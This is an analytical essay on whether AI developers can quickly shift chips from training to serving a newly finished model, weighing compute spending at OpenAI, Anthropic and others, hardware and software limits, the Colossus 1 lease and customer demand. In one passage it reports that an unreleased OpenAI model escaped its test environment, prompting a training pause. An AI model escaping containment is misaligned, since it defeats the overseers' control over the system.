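The obvious use for the freed machines is training the next model. Anthropic's December disclosures included three unreleased models, which 机器之心 dates to August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. A developer that produces a new model every month or two either trains several at once or starts the next as soon as the last is done, so few of its machines sit idle.

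Experiments compete for the rest. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that exploratory research gets more compute than training "the actual artifact", which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. Chen helps allocate that compute. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects, and he said the hardest part is telling people that OpenAI can't fund theirs. So when a training run ends, projects that lost out in the last ranking are waiting for its machines. By the time of Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen was giving large blocks of compute to three to five main bets in each research group, plus a flexible pool for managers to use. Managers with such a pool can put spare machines to work without waiting for the next ranking.

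Developers also use existing models to write training material, called synthetic data, for new models. A better model can write better material, so finishing one gives the developer a new reason to keep machines in R&D.

Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of "switching" a training cluster to inference, because much of reinforcement learning is already inference. Suppose the developer trains on a quarter of the tokens that the model generates. For each token used in training, generating four tokens takes 8N operations and the training step takes 6N. Generation also uses the hardware less efficiently. If it runs at 10% utilization and the training step at 40%, generation takes about 84% of the machine time. Such a cluster spends most of its time running copies of the model on practice problems. The machines can clearly run the finished model, which supports premise 3, but the model's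 successor will need the same kind of practice.

Timing is another difficulty. If GPT-4.5's run ended in September 2024, about five months passed before customers could use the model. OpenAI probably spent some of that time on further training and testing, which may not have needed the whole cluster. A developer's own staff can use a model long before its release, so a surge of labor inside the company could come sooner. But to sell customers a surge of labor in February, OpenAI would have had to leave tens of thousands of chips idle over the winter or take them back from other work.

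### When serving is worth more than the next model

The opportunity cost of using a freed machine one way is the value of its best alternative use. Running the new model for customers brings in revenue now, while using the machine for research brings the next model and its revenue closer. The developer gains by moving machines to serving customers only until the next machine would be worth more in research. The end of a training run doesn't by itself change how much a machine is worth in either use.

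A developer can also rent the machines out. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX built data centers for its own AI models and now rents part of their capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Machines that one developer no longer needs can therefore become a competitor's research cluster, which adds no copies of the new model.

OpenAI temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month Pro plan in September 2026, shortly after releasing GPT-6 Astra, because heavy use of the model had strained its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A deployment overhang should have made capacity plentiful at that point. OpenAI turned away new customers instead of moving enough machines to serve them, as one would expect if it valued using those machines for research more. It may also have done so because the heaviest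 users cost more than the flat fee they pay, or because moving machines would have been too slow.

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had paused work on training its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its test environment. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted "resources" towards safety. That could mean staff as much as machines, but it suggests that a developer may have priorities other than serving customers when training stops.

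The best reply is that past choices were made when models could do only parts of most jobs. A model able to replace skilled workers would make serving far more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents could run 7 million digital workers, or about 15 per chip. Its low estimate is 400,000 workers, or just under one per chip. If those workers could do whole jobs and a day of their work sold for $400 (eight hours at $50, the low end of Epoch AI's range for a software engineer), each chip would bring in between $330 and $5,800 a day, compared with a rental cost of about $48 a day. Competition would push the price of the work down, but perhaps not in the first few weeks.

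Priorities inside these companies can change fast. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. An allocation from 2024 is weak evidence about a company whose habits change that fast.

But the reply also makes the finished run less important. If serving the model became worth many times the rent on the machines, the developer would have reason to take machines from experiments and synthetic data too, and could do so at any time. The released compute could then be several times larger than the final run's cluster, and the surge would begin when managers decided the model was good enough.

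The same model would also make research more valuable, partly because it could do some of the research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this could keep most of its machines in R&D even if customers offered very high prices for them.

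Governments or an agreement between developers could also change how companies divide their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI progress by moving compute out of research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that research from 66% of its compute to 20%, which releases 46% of its total compute, and serving customers ends up with 51%. If the same company finished a training run that used 22% of its research compute, as GPT-4.5's may have done, it would release about 15% of its total compute.

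## How much computing already serves users

Suppose a developer finishes a training run and moves 100,000 chips to running the new model. If 50,000 chips were already serving users, its capacity to serve them triples. If a million were, that capacity grows by 10%. A developer that quadruples its computing every year grows slightly more than that in an average month.

In the formula for the jump, 1 + F/S, S is the serving fleet. Its share of the developer's machines limits the jump, because even a developer that gave up research altogether couldn't run the new model on more machines than it has. If half the machines already served users, the number doing so could at most double, and if a fifth did, it could grow at most fivefold. Nobody expects a company to give up research altogether, but the limit is useful because it doesn't depend on how many machines a finished run releases.

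### Why the two might cost about the same

*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, written by Ege Erdil for Epoch AI in 2024, gives a theoretical reason to expect a fairly even split between training and inference. Erdil started from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which took about as much computing as generating 30 trillion. The two totals were surprisingly close, since there is no obvious reason one couldn't be a hundred times the other.

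Erdil's explanation is that developers can use more computing to train a model so that it needs less to run, or the reverse. They can train a small model on far more text than usual, which takes more computing but produces a good model that needs little to run. Or they can use less computing for training and have the model reason at length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Erdil relies on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, whose rule of thumb was that each technique can cut one kind of computing about tenfold if the other increases somewhat more than tenfold. Erdil treats the two changes as equal to keep the arithmetic simple.

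A developer that uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference could use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference, for a total of 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. Users would notice no difference in quality, and the developer would use about four-fifths less computing. A developer that uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference could save just as much by making the opposite trade. No such saving is possible only when training and inference already use equal amounts.

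The best split shifts gradually as the exchange between training and inference becomes less equal. Suppose a tenfold increase in training computing reduces inference computing a hundredfold. Raising training by 1% then cuts inference by about 2%. At the best split, a small increase in training uses exactly as much computing as it saves in inference, so training should get twice as much computing as inference. In general, if β factors of ten in training can replace α factors of ten in inference, training should get α/(α + β) of the total.

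Erdil checks the two-to-one case with 300 units of computing. If training and inference each start with 150, raising training by 26% and cutting inference by 37% keeps quality the same and lowers total computing to 283. If training starts with 200 and inference with 100, the same change raises the total to 315. A ten-to-one split in either direction would require α to be ten times β or a tenth of it, but the most lopsided technique in the review has a ratio of two.

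The argument fails if demand keeps growing after a developer has shrunk a model as far as it can without hurting quality, because the developer then has to pay for the extra inference. Erdil considers this the most plausible way he could be wrong. He also assumes that developers know in advance how much people will use a model, which they clearly don't. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which hardly anyone planning a training run the previous autumn would have allowed for.

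Growth in spending also raises training's share of a developer's current budget, because developers pay to train a model before they pay to serve it. Suppose a model's training and all its later use cost the same, as under Erdil's rule, and the typical hour of use comes six months after the typical hour of training. If the developer's spending quadruples every year, it doubles in those six months. Serving today's model then costs half as much as training the next one, so a developer could follow the rule exactly and still spend two-thirds of its current budget on training.

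### OpenAI

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so serving users took about 26% of the total. Epoch AI doubled the reported research cost to get this estimate, and without that change the share would be 31%. The inference figure looks plausible given OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion, since it implies that about half of that revenue was left after paying to run the models.

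Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Its cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, so spending on serving must have grown to about 4.5 times its 2024 level, while R&D spending rose by about 60%. The ceiling on 1 + F/S fell from about 3.8 to 2.

The figures for both years leave out the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a high estimate that these machines amount to 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If half of OpenAI's fleet served users, adding Microsoft's machines would bring serving to 60% of the combined total. OpenAI can't move these machines to research, and under an agreement renegotiated in April 2026 it no longer gets a share of the revenue from them. But they run copies of its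 models, so a count of the AI labor that existed before a new model arrived should include them.

Whether OpenAI spends more on inference than on training depends on what counts as training. It spent more on all R&D than on inference in 2024, and about the same on each in 2025. But the final training runs of released models took about a tenth of the 2024 R&D budget, or some $480 million, and inference cost nearly four times that.

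The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was serving 19 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, compared with Altman's figure of 100 billion in early 2024. The two figures may not count the same tokens, but the increase is very large. Pretraining a model on 30 trillion tokens takes as much computing as processing 90 trillion tokens with the same model. At OpenAI's October 2025 rate, that is less than five days of serving. Even if reinforcement learning tripled the size of the training run, the run would equal only about two weeks of serving.

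So Erdil's comparison between one model's training and a year of its use no longer comes out nearly even, as it did in 2024. Spending stayed level in 2025 because OpenAI does so much R&D besides final runs. The deployment overhang depends on the final run, and a final run that uses only as much computing as two weeks of serving can't release many machines relative to S unless it is very short.

### Anthropic

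Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. It derived the inference figure from The Information's report of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went to running the models. On these figures, serving users took about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of its stock market listing, provides a check on the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes from it an expense of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a technology research firm, gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months. If the full year came to $6.8 billion, the last quarter cost about $2.4 billion, compared with $2.0 billion in the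 third. That increase fits a company whose costs were growing, so the press reports seem to have had the total about right, though this doesn't confirm the split.

In the first half of 2026 the bill was $8.945 billion. Downing, who reported on the filing for Tom's Hardware, writes that most of it went to R&D and gives an estimate of less than a third for serving Claude's customers. By that estimate, serving customers took less than $3 billion, and if everything else was R&D, then R&D got more than twice as much.

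This is the best evidence against the view that running models has overtaken developing them. Serving seems to have fallen from about 40% of Anthropic's computing bill to under a third, even though the company's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. With growth that fast, Anthropic is the company where one would most expect customers to crowd out research.

Serving's share could fall because customers paid much more for each dollar of computing that Anthropic used to serve them. Revenue in the first half was $16.3 billion, so serving cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 60 cents in 2025. Some of the drop may come from accounting, since the 60-cent figure is based on a reported margin that could include costs other than chips. But total compute spending also fell relative to revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51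 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. A developer whose revenue is several times its serving costs can spend the difference on research, so rapid sales growth doesn't have to raise serving's share.

Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to the amended filing of November 2. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the second-quarter figure at $5.6 billion. Sacra warns that the total covers more than serving customers, so it doesn't show how much of the third quarter's spending went to serving. If serving still cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, it accounted for no more than $3.1 billion, or 31% of the total. That may be too low, because customers' use grew faster than revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third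 quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The share would be higher still if most of the expensive short-term compute that Anthropic bought that quarter was used to serve customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for the computing behind sales through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, and Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue as its own. Epoch AI estimates that these sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. OpenAI's figures leave out the equivalent machines at Microsoft. Excluding this computing for both companies, serving users took about a third of Anthropic's compute and half of OpenAI's. Including it for both, the shares were 40% and as much as 60%. Either way, Anthropic kept a larger share of its computing for R&D.

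| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Serving's share | Most the serving fleet could grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 3.8 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | 2 times |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under $3 billion | Under a third | More than 3 times |
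| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 4.7 times |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 21 times |

The last column assumes that every R&D machine switches to serving users and that a dollar buys the same amount of computing in both uses. The figures for the two Chinese developers come from the same Epoch AI comparison as Anthropic's 2025 figures. Z.ai could in theory increase its serving fleet 21-fold, mostly because that fleet was tiny. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model, as Sacra notes of the Chinese firms Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. A developer's own spending on serving can therefore exclude much of the use of its models.

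### Copies that work inside the company

When an Anthropic researcher has Claude write code, the company's machines run a finished model, just as they do for a customer. But no customer pays for this computing, so it would naturally count as R&D in accounts that separate R&D from serving customers. The same is true when models write training material or grade another model's answers.

Some of what the table counts as R&D is therefore already AI labor. Suppose customers use 33% of a developer's compute and its own staff use another 10% to run existing models. The AI workforce then occupies 43% of the machines before the new model arrives, and the ceiling on its growth drops from 3 times to 2.3 times. The machines that staff use don't need freeing and can load the new model the day it is ready, so any gain there comes from the better model (w_new / w_old in the formula).

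The adjustment could become large. Emberson found that OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, and a company that expects AI to do most of its research will want to run a lot of AI internally. A low serving share is then weaker evidence for a large surge than it was in 2024, when staff used the models much less.

### Dollars, chips and operations

The comparison so far has been in dollars, but a deployment overhang concerns machines, and spending and computing capacity can give quite different pictures of even similar companies' relative sizes. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but at the end of the year its data centers had about 74% as much electrical power and about 68% as much computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

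Epoch AI has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its machines late in the year, so it paid for only a few months of their use. It also relies heavily on chips that Amazon and Google designed themselves, which may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. And Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, which would explain why Anthropic looks smaller when measured in chips than in power.

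When prices change, even a single company's spending is a misleading measure of how much its computing has grown. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 76% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but more than half of the third-quarter total was for short-term compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as describing this compute as "significantly more" expensive than its long-term contracts, so its fleet must have grown by less than its spending did.

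Epoch AI's estimates of how many machines each developer was using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together, are the best available:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
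| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's number is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, a very close match. Anthropic's number depends on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity, so OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error and checked the number against an Amazon campus in Indiana that appears to serve mainly Anthropic. That campus alone had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents.

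If OpenAI's even split for 2025 still held at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users. A year earlier, its whole fleet was about 386,000, and a 26% share for serving users would have been about 100,000. The computing that serves users (S) would therefore have grown more than eightfold in twelve months without a sudden release of training machines. At about 15 digital workers per chip, Epoch AI's median rate from October 2025, the 870,000 would supply around 13 million digital workers.

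These totals are a year old. Some analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks this points to another fourfold increase in computing capacity. That would give OpenAI around 7 million H100-equivalents.

Counting operations gives yet another split. If a developer divides its machines evenly, trains at 40% of their maximum speed and serves at 10%, then training accounts for 80% of the useful operations and serving for 20%. Erdil's rule compares operations, so a developer that followed it at those speeds would need four times as many chip-hours for serving as for training.

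The number of chips in use at one time also depends on how long the work takes. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, using 100,000 chips for 100 days at 40% utilization, and then performs the same number of operations serving it over the following year. At 10% utilization, it needs about 110,000 chips for serving, and moving the whole training cluster over would nearly double the serving fleet. At 30% utilization, it needs only about 37,000 chips, and the same move would nearly quadruple the fleet. Training and inference use the same number of operations in both cases, so Erdil's rule alone doesn't prove that the jump must be small. The size of the jump also depends on how long the training run took and what utilization the chips reach when serving.

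The right way to measure the jump is to count chips rather than the operations they performed during training. A chip performs fewer operations per second when serving users than when training, so 100,000 chips from the training cluster add about as much serving capacity as 100,000 similar chips that were already serving users.

### Why Google and Meta are different

Figures for all of Google's or Meta's machines are of little use for this question, especially figures from before ChatGPT. Both companies run many kinds of AI model, most of which do nothing like a person's job. The largest of these are probably recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. They run whenever any of billions of people opens a feed, so a company can easily use most of its chips for inference without having much of an AI workforce.

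Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were running. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and runs Gemini for companies. Google DeepMind shares the other half with recommender systems and other internal uses. If the compute used to serve Gemini to cloud customers is counted as DeepMind's, its share is slightly under half of the total, according to a guess from Epoch AI. Meta split its compute about evenly between advanced AI and recommender systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates, but has since shifted towards advanced AI.

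The intervals for both in Epoch AI's table are wide mostly because of this uncertainty. These totals don't provide a split between R&D and serving comparable to those for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a chip that ranks advertisements belongs in neither category.

The parent companies can move chips from their other businesses to run a new model, an option OpenAI and Anthropic lack. To run a very large number of copies of a new Gemini model, Google could take chips from its recommender systems or stop renting some out to cloud customers. Those two uses together occupy more chips than DeepMind's entire fleet. Google would lose advertising revenue or have to break cloud contracts, and it could do either whether or not a training run had just finished.

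## Turning training machines over to serving

The comparisons so far assume that chips in a training cluster could start serving users immediately. Training and serving often use the same model of chip. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips for everything, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of them on long contracts, so it doesn't have to give up a cluster when a training run ends. But training and serving place different demands on the network, the building and the software. Some of these differences could prevent a switch altogether, while others would only make the machines less efficient at serving.

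### What each job needs

In training, thousands of chips work on one set of weights. Each group of chips calculates from its own share of the text how the weights should change, and all the groups must combine their results before any can continue. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes for each change, every group has about 2 terabytes to exchange, often every few seconds. Developers therefore pay for very fast links across the whole cluster.

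Serving needs far less communication than training, because each copy of the model works alone. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. That server can answer users without exchanging data with other servers. Very little data has to enter or leave the building. The example cluster that processes 900 billion tokens a day would handle about 3.6 terabytes of text a day, or 42 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry.

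A training cluster thus has a much better network than serving requires. The excess wastes money but doesn't slow the copies down, and it can even help. Once the weights are loaded, a server's eight H100s have only 140 gigabytes left for the stored records of what users have written. If the operator spreads one copy over two servers, 780 gigabytes are left, almost three times as much per chip. This works well only if the servers have a fast connection, which a training cluster already has.

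Memory is more likely to limit output, since a chip spends much of its time fetching weights when a model generates text. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has about three-quarters more memory and can fetch data from it about 40% faster. The two count as equal in H100-equivalents, although the H200 is clearly better for serving.

A chip failure does less damage in serving than in training. If each chip breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 has a breakdown every 26 minutes. In training, any one breakdown can halt the whole run until the system restarts from its last saved state. In serving, it takes out one of 12,500 servers, and users' requests go to another. Losing the whole site does more damage in serving, because a training run can resume the next day but customers want an answer immediately. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping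 some capacity elsewhere.

Distance from users adds little to the wait for a long answer. A signal takes about 0.12 seconds to travel through 12,000 kilometers of optical fiber and back, while an answer of 1,000 tokens at 35 tokens a second takes almost half a minute. The delay would matter more in a spoken conversation, or for an agent that makes hundreds of short requests. The law can be a harder limit than distance. A cluster in Tennessee can't serve a customer whose data has to stay in Europe, and Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region.

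Demand also rises and falls over the day. If demand in the busiest hour is 1.5 times the average, a fleet large enough for that hour is a third idle on average. The operator can use the idle machines for work that isn't urgent, such as long agent tasks or writing training data, so this problem is smaller for copies that work inside the company.

These efficiency losses change the formula for the jump from 1 + F/S to 1 + eF/S, where e is the serving work released machines do as a fraction of what an equally large part of the existing fleet does. If the released machines are 20% as large as the serving fleet and e is 0.7, they add 14% to serving capacity instead of 20%.

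### Chips, software and control

Some developers now buy machines specifically for serving. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced a deal with Nvidia for "next generation inference compute". In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* presented a chip that the company had designed for running models. One of the chip's main selling points was more output per kilowatt.

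Training machines can still serve users alongside chips like this, but the chips lower e because they are better suited to serving than training machines are. They also raise S, because the serving fleet can grow before a training run ends.

Software can prevent training machines from serving a model at all. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different low-level programs for the heaviest arithmetic. To move a model from one type of chip to another, engineers have to write or adapt those programs, decide how to divide the weights among chips with different amounts of memory, and check that the model's answers are still as good, since small rounding differences can change what it writes.

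Anthropic trains and runs Claude on all three. Forlini reports that the company has also built software that decides which work to run on which chips, including AMD's, and that this took "years of significant investment". With that software, moving another Claude model of similar design should be fairly quick. A developer that had only ever used Nvidia chips would find a newly available TPU cluster much less useful at first.

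But the machines freed by a training run are usually familiar to the developer, which has just spent months using them, often to run the model during reinforcement learning. The exception is a developer that trains on one type of chip and generates the practice attempts on another. It has working software for running the model, but not on the chips that became free.

Developers also lack full control over some of the machines that run their models. Cloud companies sell access to Claude or OpenAI's models on machines that belong in S but can never be part of F. When a new model comes out, the cloud company has to install it on these machines, and the company has other uses for its chips. Anthropic warned investors that its three main suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

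### The Colossus lease

The best-documented case of a repurposed training cluster is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI built near Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its Grok models. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its larger successor, Colossus 2.

xAI had built the first site very fast, installing whatever Nvidia chips it could get. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites a count by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities of roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. Since a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, that comes to around 250,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate of 300,000.

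Colossus 1 was a poor place to train Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that aging network equipment made the delays worse. According to *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a fuller account of the same report, SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on all three campuses together. It decided that renting out Colossus 1 was worth more than fixing it. Ten miles of fiber delays a signal by less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the old equipment and link capacity probably mattered more than the distance.

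Both accounts also blame the mixture of chips. When all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware treats this as the main reason xAI reportedly achieved only 11% utilization, against 40% or more at Meta and Google. But going by the chip counts, if every GB200 slowed to the speed of an H100, the cluster would lose only about 12% of its maximum speed, which is nowhere near enough to bring 40% down to 11%. Most of the shortfall must have come from something else, perhaps the network or the software.

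Whatever its cause, this kind of waiting mostly affects training. When the machines are serving users, an H200 server can respond without waiting for an H100 server.

SpaceX also had few other uses for the site. In a post quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026), Musk wrote that training had already moved to Colossus 2 before he agreed to the lease. Fortune (2026) adds that Grok's users didn't generate enough work to fill the machines. Anthropic had the opposite problem. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its usage in early 2026 was growing at an annual rate of 80-fold.

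Anthropic announced the deal on May 6 and expected access to more than 220,000 chips "within the month". It wanted them for inference, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that the chips would process requests from subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans.

The same day, Anthropic doubled how much paying subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming agent, in any five-hour period. It also stopped lowering Pro and Max subscribers' limits at busy times and let software companies send many more requests to its Opus models. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* describes these changes as Anthropic immediately using the new capacity.

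The switch probably wasn't that fast. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post quoted by Techopedia that the company would be ramping up Claude on Colossus "in the next few days", so the limits apparently went up before the new machines were doing much. Anthropic also credited its other recent computing deals for the increase, and a company that knows a large delivery is coming can run its existing machines closer to capacity for a week or two.

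The contract is better evidence of the speed. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison also quotes, sets the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. On May 20, Brown wrote that Anthropic would add GB200s at Colossus 2 "throughout June", according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. The plan was therefore to have the first machines running Claude within days of the announcement and the full capacity after about eight weeks.

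Anthropic seems to have paid heavily for this speed. At $2 per H100-hour, Colossus 1 would rent for about $440 million a month. The remaining $810 million of Anthropic's monthly payment covered the chips at Colossus 2 and possibly, as Epoch AI suspects, a large premium.

A developer could probably switch its own machines to serving faster. Anthropic had to install its software on another company's computers, connect them to its own systems and protect Claude's weights at a competitor's site. But it already knew how to run Claude on Nvidia chips, and xAI had already moved its training elsewhere, so nobody had to interrupt a training run.

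By a rough estimate, the new capacity would have increased Anthropic's serving fleet by almost half in a month or two. Epoch AI put Anthropic's whole fleet at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the fleet then grew at a fourfold annual rate, it had about 1.9 million by early May, and if a third of those served users, the serving fleet was about 630,000. Adding 300,000 to that gives an F/S of about 0.5, far more than a typical Claude training run could release.

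The worldwide gain may have been smaller. Around the time of the deal, xAI gave customers less than two weeks' notice that it was withdrawing Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap model that some had only recently adopted. Willison asked whether xAI had been running it on Colossus 1. If so, some of the new copies of Claude replaced copies of Grok.

SpaceX freed Colossus 1 by moving training to a newer site, Colossus 2, where Grok 5 was still in training when Anthropic moved into Colossus 1. This timing fits poorly with the usual account of a deployment overhang, in which finishing a model frees the machines that trained it. Developers may often reassign aging clusters this way, keeping the newest and most uniform machines for training and using the rest to serve users. Machines would then switch from training to serving when new data centers open, which could be months before or after a model is ready.

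SpaceX can also reverse the switch, though slowly. According to the prospectus, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, while Musk has described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. He has said that SpaceX might need the machines back if computing became very scarce. So far the arrangement has grown. Between May and October, Anthropic signed SpaceX deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. By November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting out computing, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

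### How long a switch takes

The fastest change is to load a new model onto machines that already serve users. Copying 500 gigabytes to a server takes 40 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. Each server that has the weights can pass them on, so the number of loaded servers doubles every 40 seconds, and a fleet of more than 30,000 servers could have the new weights after 15 doublings, or about ten minutes. In practice a developer would take longer, because it has to keep the old model running for current users and would want to try the new one on a small share of requests first.

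Installing new chips is much slower. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that customers began paying for hardware about three months after it was delivered, and by late 2025 CoreWeave had cut this to weeks. A new building takes longer still. SpaceX says the first Colossus site was running after 122 days, while Tom's Hardware writes that large AI data centers can take years.

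| Change | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New weights on machines that already serve users | Minutes to copy, hours or days to introduce safely | The calculation above, plus a guess about testing |
| A developer's own training cluster, with serving software ready | Days to a few weeks | A guess, based on the Colossus lease |
| Another company's cluster of familiar chips | Days for the first machines, about two months for all of them | The Colossus lease |
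| Newly delivered chips in an existing building | Weeks to three months | CoreWeave, reported by Epoch AI |
| A type of chip the developer has never used | Probably months | A guess; Anthropic's software for several types took years |
| A new site | Four months at best, often years | Colossus 1 and Tom's Hardware |

A developer with suitable software could therefore switch a training cluster to serving quickly enough to fit the claim of a surge within weeks. Premise 3 mostly holds, provided the developer wants to switch and controls the machines.

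The delay reduces the jump a little, because the serving fleet keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose the released machines are 20% as large as the serving fleet on the day training ends, and the fleet is growing fourfold a year. If the switch takes a week, the released machines will equal 19% of the fleet when they start serving, and if it takes two months, they will equal 16%.

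## What limits the number of copies in use

A developer may be able to switch its training machines to serving within weeks but still gain little if there isn't enough demand for the extra copies. Premise 4 assumes there is useful work for all of them. A common objection is that customer demand already limits how many copies run, so additional machines would mostly sit idle.

### The case that demand is the limit

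A company that gets access to a better model doesn't immediately have more work ready for it. Managers have to choose which jobs to hand over, engineers have to connect the model to the company's files and software, and someone has to check the results. This can take months, while a deployment overhang concerns the first few weeks.

Most companies also buy very little AI. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and can see what its customers spend, found in June 2026 that the median firm paid about $11 a month per employee. The top 1% of firms paid $7,449, about 650 times as much. A basic ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so the median firm spent enough for roughly one subscription for every two employees. A chip shortage doesn't explain this well, because basic subscriptions have mostly stayed on sale. Even programmers have been slower to adopt AI than their reputation suggests. In a 2025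 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, cited by Epoch AI, only about 47% of developers used AI every day.

Anthropic's financial results give the objection some support. Nolan reports that the company's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearly saturated.

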